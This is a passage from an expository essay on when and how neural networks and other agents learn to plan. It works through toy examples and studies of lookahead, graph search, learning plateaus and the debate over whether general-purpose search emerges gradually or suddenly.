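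Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested the Qwen-3 models and found little planning of this kind. When they pushed the larger models towards a new rhyme, the models used it about 40% of the time. But the words the models wrote while being pushed made that rhyme no more likely than the words of the original line did. Planning over shorter distances was clearer. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it. Suppressing its representation of "accountant" made "an" less likely.

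Hanna and Ameisen found that the models used separate mechanisms for different tasks rather than reusing one planner. This counts against the third premise, at least for a single pass of models of this size. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn to plan only after using up simpler ways to reduce the training loss, and that they learn it first where it reduces the loss most.

Ordinary training may also put little pressure on a model to plan. If the model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still receives the correct "an" as input for its next prediction, so the mistake doesn't affect what follows. When a model learns from rewards for text it has written, an early mistake stays in the text and can spoil the rest. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that such models may face more pressure to plan.

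## Which forms lower training loss on their own

Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models turn to planning only after simpler methods, and the same could be true of every form between a stored response and general-purpose search. A form lowers the loss on its own if adding it to what the agent already has improves performance on the training tasks more than using the same computation elsewhere could.

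Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, expressed this test as a formula for an animal that can either act from habit or deliberate. In their model, the habit system stores an estimate of each action's value and how uncertain that estimate is. From these it calculates how much extra reward the animal would get, on average, if it knew the action's true value. The animal deliberates about an action only if

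$$\text{value of perfect information} > \bar{R}\,\tau$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average reward the animal earns per unit of time, and $\tau$ is the time deliberation takes.

The rule for planning depth described earlier assigns the same value to time, but applies it to one simulated step. Sezener and colleagues object that the older model assumes deliberation always continues until it finds the true value.

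Training a network involves no explicit calculation of this kind. But a network of fixed size can perform only a limited number of steps for each answer, as Vendrov objected, so the steps it uses for search are not available for anything else.

### The parcel example, solved

The parcel building is small enough that we can calculate exactly what each form adds. In setting 1 the rooms and the parcel stay in place, in setting 2 the parcel moves, and in setting 3 someone also shuffles the rooms and provides a floor plan. The table shows the share of runs in which each agent finds the parcel.

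| Agent | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored policy that ignores the goal | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| One-step lookahead without learned values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Stored door-to-room predictions, combined with the goal | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| Two-step search | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The stored policy always goes to the same room, which is enough only if the parcel never moves.

An agent with one-step lookahead sees no reward behind either entrance door, so it has to guess. If it reaches the right junction, it sees the parcel's room behind one of the doors and takes that door.

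The stored predictions record which room each pair of doors leads to. They work for any goal while the rooms stay in place. Once the rooms move between runs, every pair of doors leads to every room equally often, so the predictions no longer help in choosing a route.

Two-step search succeeds in all three settings, provided that it can read the current layout from the floor plan.

A complete table of responses would also succeed every time. There are three places to choose a door, four possible goals and 24 ways to arrange the rooms. The table therefore needs 3 entries in setting 1, 3 × 4 = 12 in setting 2 and 3 × 4 × 24 = 288 in setting 3.

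A 288-entry table is easy to store, so the agent doesn't strictly need search in this building. A third row of doors changes that, because the table would need about 2.26 million entries. After 10,000 random runs, the agent would have seen only about 3% of the 322,560 possible inputs at the entrance, but a three-step search would still compare only eight routes.

How much a form helps depends on what varies in training. In setting 2, adding goal-dependent predictions to the simplest agent raises its success from 1/4 to 1, so search cannot raise it further. In setting 3, the same predictions add nothing, but one-step lookahead raises success to 1/2 and a second step raises it to 1. In setting 1, replacing the stored policy with one-step lookahead would halve the agent's success.

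Computation time can change the ranking again. Suppose that walking through the building takes 5 seconds and two-step search adds 3 seconds. In setting 2, an agent with stored predictions finds a parcel every 5 seconds, while a searching agent needs 8 seconds for each. In setting 3, the agent with stored predictions finds a parcel only every 20 seconds on average, so the searching agent is faster at 8 seconds. It would remain faster as long as the search computation took less than 15 seconds.

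### A planning task that doesn't reward planning

Planning can add little reward even in a task that seems to require it. Akam, Costa and Dayan found that in the original two-step task, where a first choice leads to one of two screens, a planner earned almost no more than a model-free learner when each used its best settings.

In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) checked whether this held for other settings. They simulated agents with planning weights from 0 to 1, combined with many learning rates and degrees of randomness in choice. They repeated the simulations 1,000 times with new reward probabilities. Across the whole range, agents that planned more earned practically no more reward.

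Five features of the task explain why:

1. **Similar options.** The chances of reward stay between 25% and 75%, so two options differ by only about 17 percentage points on average.
2. **Slow changes.** The chances of reward drift so gradually that a model-free learner can keep up with them.
3. **Rare transitions.** On 30% of trials, the planner's first choice leads to the screen it was trying to avoid.
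4. **A second choice.** Planning affects only the first choice. Each screen usually has a fairly good option, and a model-free agent can find it just as well once it gets there.
5. **Uninformative results.** A single win or loss is weak evidence about an option's chance of reward, so the planner has to work from poor estimates.

Kool and colleagues tested 32 versions of the task, covering every combination of five fixes for these problems. No single fix had much effect, and one made planning slightly less useful. All five together strengthened the relationship between planning and reward about 230-fold.

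The version with all five fixes starts each trial with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other to a purple one. Each planet gives between −4 and 5 points, and the amounts change quickly. After earning 5 points on the red planet, a planner can pick the ship that flies there from either pair, while a model-free learner has to learn about each pair separately.

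Kool and colleagues then gave 406 people either the new task or the original one, and analysed the choices of 381. In the new task, people who planned more earned more, with a correlation of 0.55 between planning and earnings. In the original task the correlation was 0.10, which could easily be chance. In the new task, the fitted line rose from 0.58 points per trial with no planning to 1.25 with planning alone. Attention could explain some of this, since attentive people may both plan more and make fewer mistakes, but the simulations predicted a benefit from planning itself.

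People also planned more in the new task, with a median weight of 0.48 compared with 0.27. They may have noticed that planning earned more reward, but Kool and colleagues point out that they might also have been reacting to the deterministic transitions or the possibility of losing points.

Oddly, people planned in the original task even though planning did not increase their reward. Kool and colleagues suggest that participants expected planning to help because it usually does in everyday life, or that they used the transitions because the instructions had explained them. A network trained only on this task would have neither everyday experience nor instructions, and reward alone would hardly push it towards planning.

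The benefit of planning can also depend on the agent's other settings. In the simplified task that Akam, Costa and Dayan designed, planning clearly helped only agents that learned slowly and chose consistently. An agent with different settings might gain little from planning more until those settings changed too.

### Prey in open and cluttered spaces

In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) asked when planning would help an animal survive. They simulated prey crossing a 15 × 15 grid to reach safety at least 14 moves away. A predator moved 1.5 times as fast as the prey on average. It chased the prey 75% of the time and otherwise moved at random.

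The planning prey used Monte Carlo tree search to simulate up to 5,000 future states before every move. With four possible directions, that is enough to explore about six moves ahead, since $4^6$ is 4,096. The habitual prey chose a route that had worked for the planner and followed it to the end, whatever the predator did. It became more likely to reuse routes that led to survival.

In an empty arena, the researchers varied how far the prey could see, from one to five squares ahead. Prey that saw farther survived more often and gained more from simulating many states. But habit did about as well as the best planner at every range, with no significant difference. Successful prey mostly kept to the edges, so a stored route was good enough.

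The researchers then added obstacles and let the prey see as far as the obstacles allowed. They measured clutter by its entropy, which is 0 for an empty grid and 1 when obstacles fill half the squares. The second column of the table gives the approximate share of squares blocked at each entropy level.

| Entropy | Squares blocked | Survival with planning and habit |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.3 | 0–5% | No significant difference |
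| 0.4–0.6 | 8–15% | Higher with planning |
| 0.7–0.9 | 19–32% | No significant difference |

Northwestern Engineering's *Hunting in Savanna-like Landscapes May Have Poured Jet Fuel on Brain Evolution* (2020) reports that few prey survived in the open or in dense clutter, whether or not they planned. MacIver explains that prey in the open can do little but run away. In dense clutter, they have few routes and can't see far enough to plan. In moderate clutter, the planning prey could hide behind obstacles and change route depending on where the predator went.

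Planning in these moderately cluttered spaces also depended on good vision. When the researchers limited the prey's view to one, three or five squares, planning no longer did significantly better than habit had done with a full view. The prey often lost sight of the predator and planned around the wrong position.

Constant planning wasn't necessary either. Another version of the prey planned only when entering or crossing well-connected areas and used habit elsewhere. In the environments where planning mattered most, its survival did not differ significantly from that of prey that always planned, although the result ($p = 0.09$) does not rule out a small loss.

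This experiment probably underestimates how well stored responses can work. The habitual prey could not react to the predator after setting off, but a stored-response policy can take the predator's position as an input. On this grid, the two animals can occupy at most 225 × 225 = 50,625 pairs of squares, so a table with a response for each pair would be feasible. The policy would also need memory for when the predator was out of sight.

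The simulation also ignores the time and computation that planning requires. The predator waits while the prey plans, and the prey has a perfect map and an accurate model of how the predator chooses its moves. Mugan and MacIver think their planning method requires too much computation for a real animal. The results therefore show where planning could improve survival, but not whether the improvement would justify the computation.

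### A penalty on description length

When training penalises complexity as well as optimising reward, it can be worthwhile to learn a simple stored policy alongside a more flexible one.

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, trained agents that each had two networks. The *control policy* $\pi$ chooses the actions, and the *default policy* $\pi_0$ learns a simpler version of the same behaviour. Training maximises

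$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\big[L(\pi_0) + L(\pi \mid \pi_0)\big]$$

$R$ is the total reward. $L(\pi_0)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the default policy, and $L(\pi \mid \pi_0)$ is the number of extra bits needed to describe how the control policy differs from it. The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty per bit. To penalize complicated default policies, the researchers added noise to the default network during training.

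Suppose the agent in the parcel building is at the right junction, and the parcel is in room C on 90% of runs and in D on the rest. The default policy ignores the goal and takes C's door 90% of the time. When the input shows that the parcel is in D, the control policy balances the reward of 1 against a penalty for departing from the default, measured in bits. If the penalty is 0.1 units of reward per bit, the best control policy takes D's door 99% of the time. If it is 0.5 per bit, the best control policy takes D's door only 31% of the time, so the agent usually goes to the wrong room even though its input includes the parcel's location.

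Moskovitz and colleagues found a similar division in a navigation task with two goals, one of which came up more often. Both networks received a cue that identified the goal, but the default network learned to ignore it. When the researchers removed the control network, the agent always went to the more common goal. Agents trained with the penalty also learned to reach new goals faster than agents trained on reward alone.

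The default policy also made the agent slower to change its behavior. In another simulation, an action first earned a reward and then stopped affecting it. The longer the action had earned the reward, the more slowly the agent gave up the action, because the default policy had come to copy it.

The evidence that this penalty produces planning is weaker. In a two-step task with changing transitions, the control policy's choices resembled a planner's and the default policy's resembled a model-free learner's, but only under carefully chosen settings. Under most other settings, the patterns were mixed, and either network could show more signs of planning. The experiment also started with two separate networks, so it doesn't show that training would divide a single network this way.

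### Learning to make use of plans

An agent may also have to learn how to plan before planning is useful. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that could write a plan before acting. It used Crafter, a Minecraft-like survival game, and a task in which the agent searches for a route through a network it can only partly see.

Without further training, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters did best in both tasks when it planned every few steps, rather than before every action or never. In the network task, the agent that planned before every action retraced its steps most often, perhaps because each new plan could contradict the last.

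The researchers then trained a smaller Llama model on Crafter by reinforcement learning. Agents that could plan did worse than agents that only acted, so reward alone did not teach them to plan well. In another comparison, the models imitated 1,024 games by the larger model before reinforcement learning. One group saw the larger model's plans and actions, and the other saw only the actions. This time, the group that had seen the plans did better after reinforcement learning.

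Later, a penalty for each word of planning reduced how much the agents planned, with little loss in performance. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the planning had moved inside the network. The network could also have learned stored responses good enough to make many of the plans unnecessary.

### What each form adds

The table applies the test to each form. "Adds nothing" means that the form doesn't improve performance on the training tasks, so any computation it uses is wasted. A form that improves performance can still fail the test if it uses too much computation.

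| Form | What must already exist | When it helps | When it adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-response policy | Inputs that distinguish the situations | The same or similar situations recur | The right action depends on information missing from the input |
| One-step lookahead | A model of the next step, and rewards or values to score the result | The stored values are better than the stored actions | The stored actions are already the best ones, or every next state has the same score |
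| Search to a fixed depth | A model that stays accurate over several steps | The layout varies, or stored values are poor | The stored values already rank the actions correctly |
| Successor representation | A stable layout and a way to learn the reward in each state | Rewards move but the layout stays the same | Rewards never move, or the layout changes completely on every run |
| Goal-conditioned policy | A goal in the input and practice with varied goals | Goals vary but resemble those in training | Only one goal ever occurs |
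| Domain-specific planner | A model of the domain, a supply of possible moves and a way to score plans | New problems of one type keep appearing | Stored responses already solve the problems |
| General-purpose search | Models that cover many kinds of problem, a way to represent goals and methods for simplifying problems | Many types of goal occur, often in new combinations | Training contains one type of goal, and a domain-specific planner already handles it |

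## Which transitions look discontinuous

A form that would help an agent is of no use if training can't reach it. Gradient descent changes the weights a little at a time, so nothing in a network literally jumps. People who call a transition discontinuous usually mean one of three things:

1. **A break in the algorithm.** The agent goes from one method to another with no working version in between.
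2. **A sudden fall in training loss.** The loss stays nearly flat for a long time and then drops quickly.
3. **A sudden change in behaviour on new tasks.** The agent fails at unfamiliar problems until some point in training, then soon succeeds at them.

Each can happen without at least one of the others. Suppose a programmer takes the agent with stored door-to-room predictions in setting 2 of the parcel building and gives it two-step search instead. The algorithm changes abruptly, but the loss stays the same because both agents always find the parcel. Their results differ only in setting 3, where two-step search raises the success rate from 1/4 to 1.

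The loss can also drop sharply while the algorithm changes gradually. In the earlier toy model of a search routine, four parts had strengths $u_1$ to $u_4$ and the loss was $(1 - u_1u_2u_3u_4)^2$. If all four strengths start at 0.1 and follow the gradient continuously, they take about 24 units of time to reach 0.5, and the loss falls only from 1 to 0.88. In the next 0.9 units they reach 0.9, and the loss falls to 0.12. The same four parts grow throughout, lowering the loss slightly even before the sharp drop, and no new part appears during it.

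Behaviour can change sharply even when the skill behind it improves steadily. If an agent's accuracy at each door rises from 90% to 99%, its chance of getting through 20 doors without a mistake rises from 12% to 82%. Similarly, in the worked example from the two-step task, the preferred choice switches as soon as the planning weight $w$ passes 0.71. Categorical tests, such as the detour test, can therefore show which method an agent uses but not how suddenly that method developed.

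### Learning in steps

The toy model suggests that training slows down when several things have to be right together. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, worked out how much it slows down for a class of simple functions. (SGD stands for stochastic, or randomly sampled, gradient descent.) In one version of their problem, a network receives $d$ inputs, each +1 or −1 at random, and only a few of them affect the answer. Two functions of the same four inputs show the contrast:

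$$f_1 = z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$$
$$f_2 = z_1z_2z_3z_4$$

A network can learn $f_1$ one input at a time. The average answer is 1 when $z_1$ is +1 and −1 when $z_1$ is −1, so $z_1$ is useful by itself. Once the network responds to $z_1$, the product $z_1z_2$ makes $z_2$ easier to find, and so on for the remaining inputs. The network can't learn $f_2$ this way, because even three of the four inputs together don't help predict the answer. The fourth is equally likely to make it +1 or −1.

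Abbe and colleagues measure this difference by the function's *leap*. They list the sets of inputs $S_1, S_2, \dots$ that appear in its products, in whichever order keeps the largest jump smallest, and count how many new inputs each product adds:

$$\text{Leap} = \min_{\text{orders}}\ \max_i\ \big|\,S_i \setminus (S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_{i-1})\,\big|$$

The leap of $f_1$ is 1 and the leap of $f_2$ is 4. For a leap of $L$, they conjecture that the number of training steps grows as

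$$d^{\,\max(L-1,\,1)}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs and the constants ignored, $f_1$ takes about 100 steps and $f_2$ about a million. Adding one intermediate product to $f_2$, to make $z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3z_4$, reduces the leap to 2 and the cost to roughly 100 steps again. The same researchers had already found, in *The merged-staircase property* (2022), that a leap of 1 is necessary and nearly sufficient for two-layer networks to learn in a number of steps proportional to $d$.

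In one experiment, researchers trained a network of 300 neurons on a function with four products, which added one, four, four and five new inputs in turn. The loss fell in four drops, separated by plateaus that took up most of the training. During each plateau, the weights slowly lined up with the next group of inputs, but the loss barely moved until they had lined up. The researchers also proved that, for a single product, if the first layer stops training too early, even the best possible second layer can't fit the function.

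#### From inputs to parts of a search routine

The theorems cover much less than the conjecture. They apply to two-layer networks trained one layer at a time, with an extra step to stop the weights growing too large. The networks learn particular families of functions with independent, normally distributed inputs, and every training step uses a fresh example. The conjecture allows for some functions that don't follow the rule.

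These results apply to search only by analogy. A transition model or a scoring function is not an input variable, and the squares of a maze are not independent of each other, so the number of steps for a leap of 4 can't be used to estimate how long a four-part search routine would take to learn. The difficulty may still depend on how many parts must appear together rather than on the total number. A routine with ten parts could be easy to learn if each one helped as soon as it appeared.

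### Taking away the intermediate rewards

Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested this directly in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*. They used Avida, a digital evolution system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Programs earned extra time by performing logic operations on binary numbers. The hardest was "equals", which compares two numbers digit by digit and outputs 1 wherever they match.

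When simpler operations also earned a reward, 23 of 50 populations of programs evolved the ability to perform "equals". When only "equals" earned one, none of 50 did. No particular simpler operation was essential, so populations could reach "equals" by different routes. The ability appeared suddenly, in programs that differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but it also depended on many earlier mutations.

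Some of those earlier mutations had been harmful when they first appeared. Evolution can keep a harmful mutation for a while by chance, whereas gradient descent mostly follows the local slope. So Avida is good evidence that intermediate rewards matter, but it doesn't show how often a neural network would succeed without them.

#### A shortcut that hides the signal

Training can also lose its intermediate steps even when the data seem to contain them. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a task in which several separate paths of equal length lead out from a central node. The network receives the central node, a goal at the end of one path, and a shuffled list of the connections. It has to write out the path to the goal one node at a time.

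Working backwards from the goal is easy, since only one connection leads into each node. When working forwards, only the first node is difficult to choose. In standard training, the network is given the correct path so far whenever it predicts the next node, so after the first node it can look up the one connection that leads onwards. The network soon predicts all the later nodes this way, and they then provide no training signal for learning to trace the path back from the goal.

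Only the loss on the first node can still train the network to look ahead, and that loss is all or nothing. If the network could perform any of 10 operations at each of five steps back from the goal, there would be 100,000 possible procedures. In this simplified picture, all the wrong ones do equally badly, so the loss doesn't indicate which to try next.

The trained networks chose a first node at random. With five paths, they were right about 20% of the time, even after fitting 200,000 training examples perfectly. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a wrong first node, the networks almost always followed that node's path to its end, which confirmed that they were using the shortcut. Networks that learned to write the path in reverse solved the task. Some networks that never saw the earlier nodes during training also solved it, but only on the easier graphs. One of these learned the nodes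 nearest the goal first and worked back.

#### Putting the steps back

The failure turned out to depend on small details of the task. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, made it learnable in several different ways:

- hiding or replacing some of the earlier nodes during training
- training the network to rank all the remaining nodes on the path, not just the next one
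- choosing the goal at random from anywhere along the path
- mixing paths of different lengths

Each of these lets the network solve a shorter version of the problem before the full one. The last two leave the shortcut available, so blocking it isn't essential. The network learns to go back one step when the goal is two nodes away, and a goal three nodes away needs only one more repetition of the same operation.

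None of the methods kept working as the graphs grew. Frydenlund also questions whether the task tests planning. In another version, the network first had to match the start of each path with its end. This involves no choice between paths, yet the network learned the task in only 4 of 80 runs. Following a chain of connections seems to be the hard part. Frydenlund therefore warns against treating graph search as a stand-in for search in general.

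A small change to the training loss can have a large effect. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict one extra node ahead. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, accuracy rose from 50% to 100% with half a million examples. Their analysis of a simplified two-layer network suggests that the extra prediction trains the first layer to find the goal independently of the second layer, which can then learn to find the node before the goal. In the toy model's terms, one part has become useful by itself.

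Removing the shortcut explains only part of this improvement. Huang and colleagues also tested networks on trees that branch at every node, where the shortcut doesn't work. Ordinary networks made progress on these trees, but predicting further ahead still helped in most cases. On a set of logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 10% with ordinary training to 87% when the network predicted seven tokens at a time.

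### How far ahead a network can learn to look

The distribution of the training data can also supply the missing steps. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find the next node on the way to a goal in more varied graphs. When the training graphs were generated at random, most goals were only one or two steps away, and the networks did badly on distant ones. When every distance was equally common and simple shortcuts didn't help, the networks became almost perfect.

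The researchers then traced which information the network combined at each layer. For every node, the network keeps either a set of nodes reachable from it or a set of nodes that can reach it. Each layer merges overlapping sets. If one set covers node 1 to node 3 and another covers node 3 to node 5, the merged set covers node 1 to node 5. The distance covered can double at every layer, so four layers could cover 16 steps. The network does this for all nodes at once instead of following one route at a time.

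This algorithm is fairly clean, but the networks learned an imperfect version of it. Many merges combined smaller sets than they could have. A network trained on distances up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing further. As the graphs grew, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero, and larger networks were no more reliable. Letting the network write out its search one step at a time reduced the number of layers it needed, but the network still performed poorly on larger graphs.

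In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained each model at a single distance, without the easier ones. They again used graphs with separate paths of equal length, and asked only for the first node. A small transformer learned to look three steps ahead but failed at four. Fine-tuned versions of the much larger Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o managed five but failed at six. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could test only with examples in the prompt, reached seven.

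The models first learned to name any neighbour of the central node, which is no better than guessing the path. They then stayed at that level until they either learned the whole procedure and became nearly perfect, or began to memorise the training graphs.

Models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance, although some trained on five or fewer could solve problems of up to eight. The models could therefore carry out deeper searches than they could learn from scratch. When Xu and colleagues instead taught the models to write the path back from the goal, the models handled twenty steps after only 20 training updates. The search was simple but hard to discover without the written steps.

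### The transitions in turn

#### Stored responses to comparison

A network that scores every action and takes the highest-scoring one already compares stored numbers. If it also has a rough transition model, it can add a little of the model's estimate to each score and rely on the model more as the model improves, and the agent works at every mixture of the two.

This transition is hard to start because the model can't improve the choice of actions unless the scores depend on it, and making them depend on it doesn't help unless the model is useful. This is the toy problem with two parts instead of four, so starting is much easier. With both strengths at 0.1, the slope for each is about −0.2, roughly 100 times steeper than with four parts. If the network also has to predict what it will observe next, the model can develop even while the scores ignore it. The transition therefore looks gradual,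 though a network with good stored responses may gain little from making it.

#### One step to several

Looking one step further ahead repeats an operation the network can already perform. If training includes problems of every depth, each additional step lowers the loss and makes the next one easier to learn. The evidence for lookahead in the chess networks described earlier weakens with each further move, which is consistent with this account. But those studies didn't track how the lookahead developed during training.

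Xu and colleagues found that the same transition can be close to impossible without the shallower problems. Whether it looks discontinuous therefore depends more on the training data than on lookahead itself.

A network may also avoid the need for lookahead. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) had networks memorise the connections of one fixed graph of separate paths, instead of reading a new graph each time. The networks then found the right first node for goals they hadn't practised, on paths of up to 10 steps, with accuracy as high as 100%, despite receiving no training on the intermediate nodes of a route. Nodes on the same path had come to have similar internal representations, so the network could pick the first node whose representation was most like the goal's.

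Like a successor representation, this map-like arrangement stores information about distant states and works only while the layout stays the same. It also shows that a network's method can change after the loss has fallen. Networks typically stored the connections as separate facts first, which was enough to fit them, and developed the map-like arrangement only later. The researchers can't fully explain why.

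#### Fixed depth to a repeatable loop

Training can put copies of the same operation in successive layers, as it did in the graph-searching networks, but no setting of the weights makes a single pass of a standard transformer continue until it finds the goal. Moving from a fixed number of copies to "repeat until finished" is a discontinuous change in the algorithm, which a programmer has to make by adding a loop to the network's design.

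Once a network has a loop, it can gradually learn to use it. The Sokoban network extends its plans by running the same layers again, and written reasoning also gives a language model a loop. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) added a loop inside a transformer by feeding its internal state back in several times before it produced the next token. Each repetition learned to predict one token further ahead, so each had its own training signal. This substantially improved performance on mazes and Sudoku.

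A loop also requires deciding when to continue, turn back or stop. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this in theory, for agents that explore a hidden tree without being told when to branch or backtrack.

#### A fixed goal to a goal as input

A network that receives a goal can ignore it at first and then learn to respond to the different goals one by one. In setting 2 of the parcel building, the success rate would rise from 1/4 to 1/2, then to 3/4 and then to 1. A larger network might improve more smoothly, because practice with one goal also helps with similar ones.

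If the goal never varies, training does not push the network to respond to it. The chess networks have no input for specifying a different goal, and their preference for winning is probably spread over many weights that also have other functions. Separating that preference from the lookahead would not win more games, so the obstacle here is a lack of training pressure rather than a jump that training has to make.

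Varied goals can even make the previous transitions easier. When Frydenlund chose goals from all along the path, the network learned from the nearby ones the operation it needed for distant ones.

#### One domain to many

A network might come to use the same planning machinery for two kinds of problem one piece at a time, starting with how it predicts results, then how it scores them, and eventually the process that proposes and compares plans. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Wentworth's essay, pointed to another pressure towards generality. Agents in the real world often meet problems they can't have memorised a response to, and if failure is fatal, only the more general agents survive. Wentworth agreed that this was an important omission.

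Each specialised method may already work well, in which case a shared planner would at first be worse than the methods it replaced, and switching to it would raise the loss. Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms in language models, as we would expect if training stopped while the specialised methods were still in place. Constantly adding new kinds of problem during training would make specialised methods less competitive, but there is little direct evidence on whether a shared planner would then emerge, or how quickly.

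### One large gain or many small ones

Wentworth's essay suggests that a system might rapidly gain general ability if it *groks* general-purpose search. In machine learning, a model groks a task when it suddenly starts solving new cases, often long after fitting the training data. The gain would be especially large if the system had already learned many general-purpose heuristics. Suppose a network has useful heuristics for ten kinds of problem but can use each only in its own routine. A search process that could draw on all of them would improve performance on all ten kinds at once, as well as on problems that combine them.

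The essay *Clarifying mesa-optimization* takes the opposite view, that search develops gradually. It compares a network to a grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on heuristics shaped by years of calculation. On this view, networks contain a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like abilities, which improve from one model to the next without a sudden jump from no internal search to full internal search.

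The main argument, like Vendrov's, is that a single pass allows only limited computation. A clean search algorithm would need many copies of the same procedure, and heuristics could probably make better use of the layers those copies would occupy. One reader replied that a network can do many things at once in each layer, so it might have room for the copies, particularly if a general search process lowered the loss on many tasks.

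The essay also makes two testable predictions. Networks trained to solve mazes should rely on heuristics rather than repeat one procedure, and a language model should use different circuits for chess and Go even though the same search algorithm could play both. The graph-searching transformers count against the first prediction, since they repeat a merging operation from layer to layer. The merging is incomplete and a little messy, however, and Saparov and colleagues had to design the training data carefully to produce it. Hanna and Ameisen did not test board games, but the language models they studied fit the second prediction better.

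The two views conflict less than they seem to, because on the essay's account behaviour could still jump while the underlying search improves gradually. The four-part toy model behaves this way. But if a shared search process formed all at once, the algorithm itself would change discontinuously, and the essay would be wrong.

Researchers could test whether a sudden jump in behaviour reflects a sudden internal change by saving copies of a network throughout training. In each copy, they could disable the parts that matter for planning in one domain and measure how much performance suffers in the others. A larger drop would suggest that the domains share more of the parts used for planning. If this overlap grew slowly while performance on new kinds of problem stayed flat and then rose sharply, only the behaviour would have jumped. Tracking the overlap would also give researchers a warning that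 the training loss might not.
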